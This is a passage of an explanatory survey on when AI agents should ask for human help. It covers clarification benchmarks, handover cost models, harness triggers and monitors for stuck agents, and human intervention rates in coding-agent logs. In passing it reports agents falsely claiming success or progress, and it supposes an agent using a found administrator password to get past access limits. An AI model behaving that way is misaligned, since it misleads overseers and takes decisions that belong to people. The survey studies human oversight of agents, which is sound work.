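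When everything was stated, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the rules were missing, they finished about as many tasks but succeeded in none of the runs. Ambiguous rules are a fairer test than missing ones, and with them agents succeeded in 33.7% of runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 33.7% to 36.8% when the rules were ambiguous. Agents rarely asked about unclear rules, so answering their questions could not have prevented most violations.

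Agents tend to check with users who say they want to be consulted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated people. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked something in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, mostly to confirm the action. When the user told them to go ahead, they asked something in 16% of cases.

### Getting agents to ask

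The harness can affect how often agents ask for help more than the model does. In AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks when they ran in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7%, compared with 29% in the research harness used for the original benchmark. Some products' built-in instructions discourage questions once the agent has started implementing a plan, which may explain part of the difference.

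The team then added a separate tool for asking questions and told the agent that it must ask and would fail if it didn't. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53%. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, had started at 3% and reached only 12%. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and its best result was 15%. That rule suits a benchmark where the code never contains the answer, but in an ordinary project the agent would ask many questions it could have answered by reading the code.

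Training can also teach a model to ask. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, the model also received the share of blockers it had found. With four blockers, each new one adds 0.25 to that final reward. If a question has a probability *q* of finding a new blocker, its expected reward is:

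(0.3 + 0.25)*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.65*q* − 0.1

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 15%, so the model gains by asking even when a question will probably be useless. Where human attention is scarce, the penalty would have to be larger.

The team trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. The version of the paper on Scale's website, *HiL Bench*, charts the results:

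| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind | Tasks solved, before and after training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% → 7% |

The gains from training on the other kind of task suggest that the model learned something general about when to ask. But the test had only 30 tasks, so the rise from 1% to 7% amounts to about two tasks.

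A trained model also has to recognize when a question is unnecessary. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that led an agent to ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, the agent chose correctly between asking and answering 83.95% of the time. Other methods with similar rates of asking were much less accurate, so the rate alone is a poor measure of judgment.

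### Does the test exaggerate the problem?

Asking questions matters more in HiL-Bench than in most work. A developer can often fill a gap with a sensible default and mention it on delivery, but the benchmark excludes such gaps. An agent that misses a single blocker also fails the task, whereas a real user might ask for a small correction. The simulated human is also unusually rigid. It never volunteers information, and in a check against human labels, it rejected about 9% of valid questions.

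In other ways the test is easier than real work. The standing instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. The answers are immediate and correct. The simulated users in PersonaCUABench are much less reliable. 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Agents scored 0.14 on average in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others.

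Incomplete requests occur in real use. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks. The study compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers rephrased after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the last version added information, most often the scope of the question. The sample includes only rephrased questions, so it can't show how often requests are incomplete. Some users may also have learned what they wanted only by reading the first answer, in which case a clarifying question from the agent beforehand might not have helped.

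Newer models do far better on HiL-Bench. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page included these scores in early December 2026, which appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% |
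| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

Opus 4.6 solved only 24% in the paper, so the test conditions have probably changed. Even so, Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. The leaderboard doesn't give the newer models' scores with full information, so it's unclear how much of the gap remains. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them.

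GPT-5.6 Sol scored low even though it usually asked for help in ImpasseBench when it had a tool to do so. Reporting a broken environment and noticing a missing requirement may be largely separate skills, since a missing requirement doesn't trigger an error message.

The improvement on HiL-Bench doesn't yet show that agents ask well in less structured settings. In PersonaCUABench, users most often left out requirements when they requested information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of those cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. The models asked a total of 609 questions across the benchmark, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said.

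## Deciding when a human should step in

An agent that can ask for help must decide when to ask by weighing the time and compute another attempt would use against the time a person would spend helping. The same tradeoff applies when a user or harness can interrupt the agent.

### When another attempt is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has so far failed to repair the pagination. The user can call a developer now or first let the agent work for another block of, say, ten steps. The block costs *c* and has probability *p* of finishing the task, which would save human help worth *h*.

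Calling the developer now costs *h*. Trying another block first costs *c*, plus *h* if the block fails, or *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. The agent should therefore continue if:

*p* × *h* > *c*

Each failure is usually a reason to lower *p*. In an invented example where every success rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely at the start, *p* begins at 1/2 and falls to 1/(2 + *n*) after *n* failed blocks. Human help costs $20 and a block costs $2. The expected saving from the next block is $10 at first, $4 after three failures and $2 after eight. After eight failures, the saving equals the cost, so continuing and asking are equally good choices. The agent would finish eight tasks in nine before then. The $16 already spent doesn't matter, since stopping can't recover it.

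Suppose that each block also has a 1% chance of causing $200 of damage. This adds $2 of expected harm, raising the cost of a block to $4. The break-even point then comes after three failures, which one task in four would reach.

### What the one-step rule leaves out

The rule accounts only for the next block, so it undervalues work that makes a later block more likely to succeed. Reading a server log can't fix the bug by itself, so *p* is zero and the rule favors stopping. But if reading the log raises the following block's chance of success from 5% to 60%, the two blocks together cost $4 and save $12 on average.

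The number of failures is also a poor guide to *p*. A single refused permission can reduce the chance of success almost to zero, while a connection timeout hardly changes it. The value of *h* also varies, because the developer may be asleep, may not know the answer, or may first have to undo the agent's failed edits. The rule also assumes that someone can tell when a block has succeeded, but a block that produces a faulty patch saves nothing, even if the patch passes the tests.

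Finally, the rule treats asking and working as alternatives, although an agent can often ask a question and work on something else while it waits. Two models from 2026 address some of these omissions.

### Handing over partway through an answer

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) models a setup in which a weak language model can hand its task to a stronger one while writing an answer. The weak model produces up to *T* tokens. After each token *t*, the software estimates *B*ₜ, the probability that the finished answer would be right, from signals such as how uncertain the model was about its latest tokens. Each further token carries a penalty of κ, handing over carries a penalty of γ, and a wrong final answer carries a penalty of *L*. The stronger model is right with probability *q*.

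Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − *q*)*L*. Finishing the answer has an expected cost of (*T* − *t*)κ + (1 − *B*ₜ)*L*. If these were the only two options, the weak model should hand over when:

*B*ₜ < *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*

The weak model's third option is to write one more token and decide again. This can help because the next token may show more clearly whether the answer is going wrong. To account for this, Shaikh works backwards from the last token, comparing the loss from handing over at each token with the expected loss from continuing. The best policy is still a threshold on *B*ₜ, but the threshold changes over time and can rise or fall.

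The simple and optimal thresholds differed widely in a simulation where the weak model started with a 60% chance of being right and the stronger one had a 90% chance. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of 40 tokens. The simple threshold started at 0.828, well above the weak model's starting chance, so 62% of tasks went to the stronger model after a single token. The optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, when it jumped to 0.75.

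| Policy | Right answers | Computing cost per task | Tasks handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Simple threshold | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal threshold | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The last two policies beat the stronger model only because the simulation gives that model the same 90% chance of success on every task, however hard. The simulation also makes the signals independent of one another given the outcome, which isn't true of real text.

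The policy depends on an accurate estimate of *B*ₜ. Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, errors in the estimate add at most *L* times their average size to the cost. The worst case is a model that is confidently wrong. When 30% of the failing answers in the simulation looked just like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the weak model handed over less often. Estimates also have to distinguish between tasks, because an estimate of 60% for every task would be right on average but useless for deciding which ones to hand over.

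Shaikh then tested a simpler version on 257 short Python problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% of the problems and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because it abandoned many bad answers early. However, the larger model uses more compute per token.

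When a successful answer was compared with a failed one, the estimate was higher for the successful one 51% of the time at the start, which is close to chance, and 76% at the end. The test didn't include the changing thresholds that do best in the simulation. It also shows a limit of any handover between models, since the larger model failed 43 of the 97 problems that the small one failed.

### Several agents and one person

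Unlike a stronger model, a person is often unavailable and can answer only so many questions. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider a purchasing manager whose agents each handle a different order. Each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits.

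The manager is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that all the probabilities are known.

Let *p* now be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability:

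*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose an agent has asked its question and has no other work left. While the manager is away, it should keep searching as long as:

*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, and *w* is the cost of each period of delay. The manager takes 1/*a* periods on average to become available, so the bracketed term is the full cost of waiting for an answer. This is the same one-step rule, with *h* now including the cost of delay.

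With *p* = 0.6, α = 0.5, *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, and η and *w* both equal to 1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. Its first question to the manager should come immediately if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

The model shows that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask for help sooner than an idle one. In one example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, while an otherwise identical agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately and do that work while it waits. The chance that the manager has to answer is 75% for the second agent, compared with 50% for the first. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also lead to more questions while lowering the total cost. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well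 it uses a person's time.

The manager should consider all the waiting questions when choosing which to answer first. Suppose order A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while order B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't there. If these are the only two orders, the manager should answer A's question first. If there is also an order C, whose fact is certainly not in the records, the manager should instead answer B's question while A's agent searches, because a successful search would free the manager to answer C's. A priority score calculated separately for each order can't give the right choice in both cases.

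Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules for asking. They also tried it with gpt-6.1-sol agents and a scripted manager who was always right. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the method cost 11.2% less than a policy that ignored the other agents. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only ten sets of tasks, although the model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

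### Triggers a harness can use

Both models need probabilities that a harness rarely has, so in practice, harnesses rely on cruder signs that an agent is stuck. Each kind of trigger can interrupt an agent that is making progress or miss one that is stuck.

#### Step caps and identical calls

The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reminds the agent to change its approach after five identical calls in a row. It ends the run after eight identical failing calls or 300 steps, whichever comes first. These limits are typical, but the study didn't vary them, so it doesn't show what effect they had.

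A step cap will eventually stop every endless run, but it doesn't distinguish a stuck agent from a thorough one. When Fan and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens, typical runs on a set of software bugs lasted 20 to 30 turns before the context overflowed. Once the harness shortened old history, runs lasted 50 to 180 turns, and success rose by 36 percentage points on average. A cap based on the earlier runs would have cut off much of this useful work.

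Raising the step limit doesn't always help. In *CANDID*, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps left Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success on desktop tasks at about 35%. For the two models examined, longer budgets mostly replaced runs that ran out of steps with runs that wrongly claimed success.

Counting identical calls takes little compute and is easy to explain, but agents often correct a single repeat on their own. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) first set an alert to trigger after two identical calls. They raised the threshold to three because, in runs without reminders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated a call on three occasions and moved on immediately each time. *CANDID* found a similar pattern with Qwen3-VL-8B. Intervening at the third similar action raised success from 32.8% to 34.8%, compared with 33.0% when intervening at the second. These differences are not much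 larger than the variation between repeated runs.

#### Checks of progress

Yang and colleagues built ToolPulse, which also looks for less obvious repetition. One check labels each action by its purpose, such as searching, editing or testing, and looks for the same sequence three times in a row. Another compares three consecutive stretches of work on features such as the tool used, the length of the output and whether an error occurred. They tested four kinds of advice with three models on 90 bug fixes, for 1,080 assisted runs. The language model Kimi-K3 judged whether the alerts from these two checks were justified.

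| What triggered the alert | Alerts | Judged justified | Behavior then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical calls in a row | 164 | not judged | 80 of 164 |
| The same sequence of purposes three times | 48 | 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Three similar stretches of work | 1,841 | 1,134 | 715 of 1,134 |

The stricter checks rarely triggered. The check for identical calls raised alerts in only 34 runs, compared with 570 for the check for similar stretches of work. But the judge rejected 700 of the broader check's alerts, or 38%, as false alarms. The figures don't measure how many stuck agents each check missed.

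Agents often changed course after an alert, but they repaired about as many bugs as they did without assistance. One reason may be that a new approach isn't necessarily a better one. In an earlier trial with 30 of the tasks, reminders helped agents solve a few new ones but led them to fail others they had solved before. In one case, a test tool was missing. The unassisted agent installed it, while the agent that received reminders first tried to write code that didn't need it.

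Reminders can also have no effect. In *CANDID*, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B repeated the same action in 61.5% of cases after a reminder that it was looping. Sampling four possible next actions and ruling out the repeated one, combined with a check on premature claims of success, raised the model's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%, compared with 37.0% for reminders alone. Sampling alternatives at every step lowered it to 23.5%, so intervening too often can do harm.

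#### A second model's judgment

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model operate the computer and trained two classifiers to monitor it. One checks the latest reasoning and actions and calls in a stronger model if the agent seems stuck. The other detects completed stages of the task. After each one, a stronger model checks the screen and takes over if the work has gone off course. The second check is needed because some agents fail without repeating themselves.

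On test data, 91.0% of the stuck classifier's alerts were correct, and it caught 92.0% of the stuck moments. These figures measure agreement with labels from stronger language models, not with human judgments. Wei and colleagues also discarded cases where repeated labeling runs disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. The classifier for completed stages was much less accurate. Only 59.4% of its alerts were correct, and it caught 64.9% of completed stages.

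The table compares the two classifiers against checks by a stronger model at the best of three fixed intervals. The models were EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 for desktop tasks, and AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 for web tasks.

| Setup | Desktop success | Cost per task | Web success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 43.3% | $0.02 | 30.3% | $0.01 |
| Stronger model alone | 60.1% | $0.13 | 60.1% | $0.34 |
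| Small model with classifiers | 58.2% | $0.05 | 58.8% | $0.21 |
| Small model with fixed checks | 55.1% | $0.07 | 52.5% | $0.24 |

The classifiers preserved nearly all of the stronger model's success at a lower cost. But the stronger model still took 40% of the desktop steps and 56% of the web steps. If a human had to take over that often, the agent would save little work. A threshold that works for calling a cheap second model could therefore be far too sensitive for calling a person.

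#### Static analysis

Static analysis examines an agent's source code before anyone runs it. The scan by Hou and colleagues accepts a limit only if it covers the whole cycle. It rejects a condition such as "stop when the model requests no more searches", because the model may never meet it. In one project, a planner asked the model for a new plan whenever it couldn't read the last one, with no cap on requests.

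The scan raised 74 alerts, of which six were false. Without the language model that filters the results, the same analysis would have raised 272 false alarms alongside the 68 real faults. The number of faults it missed across all the projects is unknown. The scan looks only for missing limits, so it is useful before release but can't replace a check of progress during the run.

### When only a person will do

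A trigger shows that something may be wrong, but not who or what can fix it. The right response depends on why the agent is stuck:

| What is wrong | What may be enough |
|---|---|
| The agent has the evidence but hasn't put it together | a reminder that lists the evidence |
| An early mistake keeps shaping later attempts | a fresh attempt from a clean state |
| The task is too hard for this model | a stronger model |
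| Only the user knows what they want | the user's answer |
| The next step needs someone's approval | a decision by the person responsible |
| The agent lacks access it shouldn't obtain for itself | a change by an administrator |
| A mistake couldn't be undone | approval before the action |

The first three problems are worth trying to solve without a person, as long as someone or something can check the result. The reminder may still lead the agent to ask for human help, as it did in ImpasseBench, where listing the evidence prompted a weak agent to report barriers it couldn't remove.

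If a fact exists only in the user's head, such as a preference they never wrote down, *p* is zero however capable the model is, and an attempt is pointless even if it takes no time or compute. But an agent often can't tell whether a fact is missing or just hard to find. In Wang and colleagues' model of this situation, a few searches are sensible, and each failure strengthens the case for asking.

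Missing authority is different, because the agent may be able to carry out the action. An agent that could release new software without the release manager's approval might have a high chance of success, and the one-step rule would then favor going ahead. The rule shouldn't apply here, because the agent needs that approval even when skipping it would save $20. Similarly, an agent that gets past an access restriction by using an administrator's password it found has made a decision that belonged to someone else.

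Actions that can't be undone need a trigger for human help before the first attempt. Counting failures is useless if the first one deletes the only copy of a customer database. If a command has a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage, its expected harm is $500, so running it to save $20 of human help isn't justified, however likely it is to succeed. The 1% estimate is also likely to be unreliable, because serious accidents are too rare for most developers to have measured how often they happen.

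A harness can enforce this by checking the kind of action instead of looking for signs of trouble. The harness used by Fan and colleagues labels each action that reads or changes the project "allow", "ask" or "deny" before it can run. ToolPulse can block an edit to a file that the agent hasn't opened. Neither study measures how well such checks protect against irreversible damage, and the other trigger studies here mostly measure task success and cost. The case for requiring a person's approval therefore rests on how large and permanent the harm could be, not on experiments showing how often approval prevents it.

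## How often humans step in

A harness can be set up to call for human help, but users can also step in whenever they like, and logs of real use record how often they do. Rates from different studies are hard to compare. No standards body had published an agreed definition of "human intervention rate" as of September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Long running AI agents reliability*.

### What to count

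*TraceLab* (2026) divides the use of coding agents into sessions, the requests a user makes within a session, and the steps the agent takes on each request. Most other studies call a request and the work that follows it a turn. Researchers can count interventions per session, per turn or per completed task, and the three rates can move in different directions. In this invented example, the agent does more work per turn in June than in January:

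| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 400 |
| Completed tasks | 50 | 80 |
| Interventions | 50 | 40 |
| Interventions per session | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Interventions per turn | 5% | 10% |
| Interventions per completed task | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last rate is the most useful for deciding how many people a team needs, but it's the hardest to measure, because a log rarely shows whether a task is really finished.

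None of these rates measures how many interventions were needed. An intervention is needed if the agent would otherwise have failed, done damage or wasted a lot of time. Users sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to succeed, and the log still records an intervention. They also sometimes accept a faulty patch without noticing the fault, and the log then records a run that needed no help.

### Interventions in Claude Code

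Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the API other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in success makes it less likely that staff had merely stopped paying attention. But the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the number of interventions appears to cover all sessions. Claude also judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

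Anthropic staff had already been giving Claude Code less input before then. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compared internal transcripts from February and August 2025. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while average task difficulty, estimated from the transcripts, rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, so easier tasks don't seem to explain the fall. Not all human turns are interventions, because they also include ordinary requests, and the staff of an AI company aren't typical users.

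Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. But use of full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code at the time asked before each action by default, which made new users more likely to approve actions one by one.

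Longer turns could also explain the pattern, because they give users more chances to interrupt. A user with a 1% chance of interrupting after each action would interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and 9% of nine-action turns.

### Why people interrupt and why the agent stops

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by users, and 500,000 turns that Claude Code had ended itself, by their apparent cause. These were the most common reasons:

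| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| to supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | to offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | to gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| they had enough help to go on alone | 7% | to clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| to take the next step themselves | 7% | to ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
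| to change the requirements | 5% | to get approval before acting | 11% |

The 17% category is the most likely to contain unproductive loops, but it also includes agents making slow progress. At least 19% of interruptions had no obvious connection to a failure, because the user had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore exaggerate how often agents fail.

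When Claude Code stops on its own, it often needs something only a person can provide, such as a preference or a password. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests it has some sense of when it needs help, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Tests such as HiL-Bench can check whether an agent asks when it needs to, because they specify which information is missing.

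### Turn lengths and human working hours

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. By contrast, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

METR's five hours is how long a person would need for the task, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, so the difference doesn't show that users let agents work for only a fraction of the time they could. An agent that finished a five-hour task in ten minutes would add a ten-minute turn to Anthropic's data. A single task can also take several turns, and most requests in ordinary use are much smaller than the hardest tasks an agent can complete.

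Anthropic acknowledges that the measures aren't directly comparable, but suggests that together they show users granting less autonomy than models can handle. That may be true, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. A long turn isn't evidence of useful autonomy, since an agent can spend 45 minutes repeating a failed command.

### Expertise when work goes wrong

How much an intervention helps depends partly on who makes it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, by about 235,000 people. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, rather than in their job or in coding generally. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

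Anthropic looked separately at sessions that ran into trouble, meaning those whose transcripts contained strong evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, several attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. It counted a session as a verified success only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one concrete sign of success, such as passing tests. Sessions that failed without producing any code counted as abandoned.

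| How troubled sessions ended | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. Most of the improvement in partial success came between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to give most of the benefit. Even experts reached verified success in only about one in seven troubled sessions, although many successes leave no concrete evidence in the transcript.

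However, the ratings of expertise may partly depend on how the session went. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so someone who spots the agent's mistake and rescues the session may look more expert for that reason. The study therefore doesn't show how much the success rate would rise if an expert took over a novice's stuck session.

A prompt from an expert user typically led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. An uninterrupted agent may therefore still be following a person's plan closely.

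### Other counts from software work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) studied nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They also pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Counting both gives an intervention rate of 50%.

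The pushback figure is rough because a language model labeled the messages, and its labels matched human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases. The logs also omit sessions where the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, and about 16% of the logged sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of these turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found the reverse. The studies had different users and may define a question differently. All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% over roughly the same period.

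GitHub's Copilot agent works more independently. A developer assigns it an issue, and it returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the developer can merge into the project. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 of these pull requests from August to November 2025. Developers asked Copilot for more work at least once in 42% of them, and the median among those was two rounds of feedback.

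Developers merged 2,729 of the other 4,376 pull requests (58% of the total), but added their own changes to 38% of the ones they merged. They merged about 1,690, or 22% of the total, without asking for or making any changes.

Even that isn't quite a rate per task. One developer assigned the same issue to Copilot several times, and each attempt produced a new pull request. Another developer closed Copilot's 14-file pull request without comment, then fixed the issue in a separate one that changed two files. Sohail and colleagues count Copilot's attempt as having no intervention, although a person did the work.

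Developers merged 78% of the pull requests where they had intervened and 62% of the others. Their feedback may have helped, but they may also have given feedback mainly on work worth saving.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 breakdowns that led a developer to object in 20,574 sessions, some from an earlier release of the SWE-chat data. The logs showed how the breakdown ended in only 9% of cases. Of those, the agent fixed 91% after the user objected and 3% without being asked. The study leaves out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained and those that developers fixed themselves without objecting, so the 91% isn't the share of all agent errors that need a person.

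### Figures from wider use

Studies that cover other kinds of work are less detailed. TinyFish's *The intervention horizon as a design parameter* cites a field study of 86 agent systems in commercial use, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Developers may have built in these stops as checkpoints, so the figure may not show how long the agents could have worked before they needed help.

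Anthropic's data from companies that build on its models covers many fields, though nearly half of the tool calls come from software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, perhaps because nobody can approve every action in a very long run. These figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Code is unusually easy to test, and Anthropic expects people to move more slowly from approving each action to general monitoring in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

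Counting individual calls to the model makes people look much less involved. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), a Microsoft Research study of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, found that 87% of calls came from the agent continuing its own work rather than from a new prompt. That figure measures how much an agent does per request, not the share of work that needed no human help.

### What a falling rate can mean

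Suppose that a team's agents need *N* interventions per 100 tasks, that people make a share *r* of these, and that people also make *U* interventions that weren't needed. The number of interventions in the log is then:

*I* = *rN* + *U*

A fall in *I* can come from any of the three. In this invented example, the log shows 12 interventions per 100 tasks at first and eight after each of four different changes:

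| | Needed (*N*) | Share made (*r*) | Not needed (*U*) | In the log (*I*) | Needed but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 80% | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| The agent improves | 5 | 80% | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| The tasks get easier | 5 | 80% | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Users trust the agent more and stop interrupting needlessly | 10 | 80% | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Users pay less attention | 10 | 40% | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Trust can also reduce attention, so the last two changes may occur together.

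An experiment by Anthropic suggests that attention can be very low. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, the study measures *r* directly for one kind of mistake, which isn't possible with ordinary logs.

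Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. In ordinary use of Claude Code, they approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. Baumann and colleagues similarly found that the step where Claude Code finishes a plan and asks to begin makes up only 0.1% of its tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions.

Rates of human intervention are hard to compare over time because an average across all users mixes changes in users and tasks with any improvement in the agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. More than 10% of users also ran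 three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less attention for each agent. In Claude Code, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026.

Changes to the product can also affect the number of human interventions. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most permission requests with the automated check in new sessions on its individual and team plans. This will reduce the number of human approvals even if the agents make just as many mistakes.

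In Tang and colleagues' data, the number of breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but the decline is hard to interpret. Agents may have improved, but developers also moved from code editors, where the rate was 0.132 per turn, to the command line, where it was 0.051. False reports of progress also made up a growing share of the breakdowns that users noticed. If these reports became more convincing, users would have missed more of them, which would also have lowered the measured rate.

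Several kinds of data could separate these explanations:

- **Audits of runs without interventions.** Experts would check a random sample for faults that a user should have caught. In the example above, they would find six missed interventions per 100 tasks if users had become less attentive, but only one if the agent had improved.
- **The same tasks with old and new agents.** Similar users would supervise both, without knowing which agent they had. If the newer agent needed less help on identical tasks, easier work couldn't be the reason.
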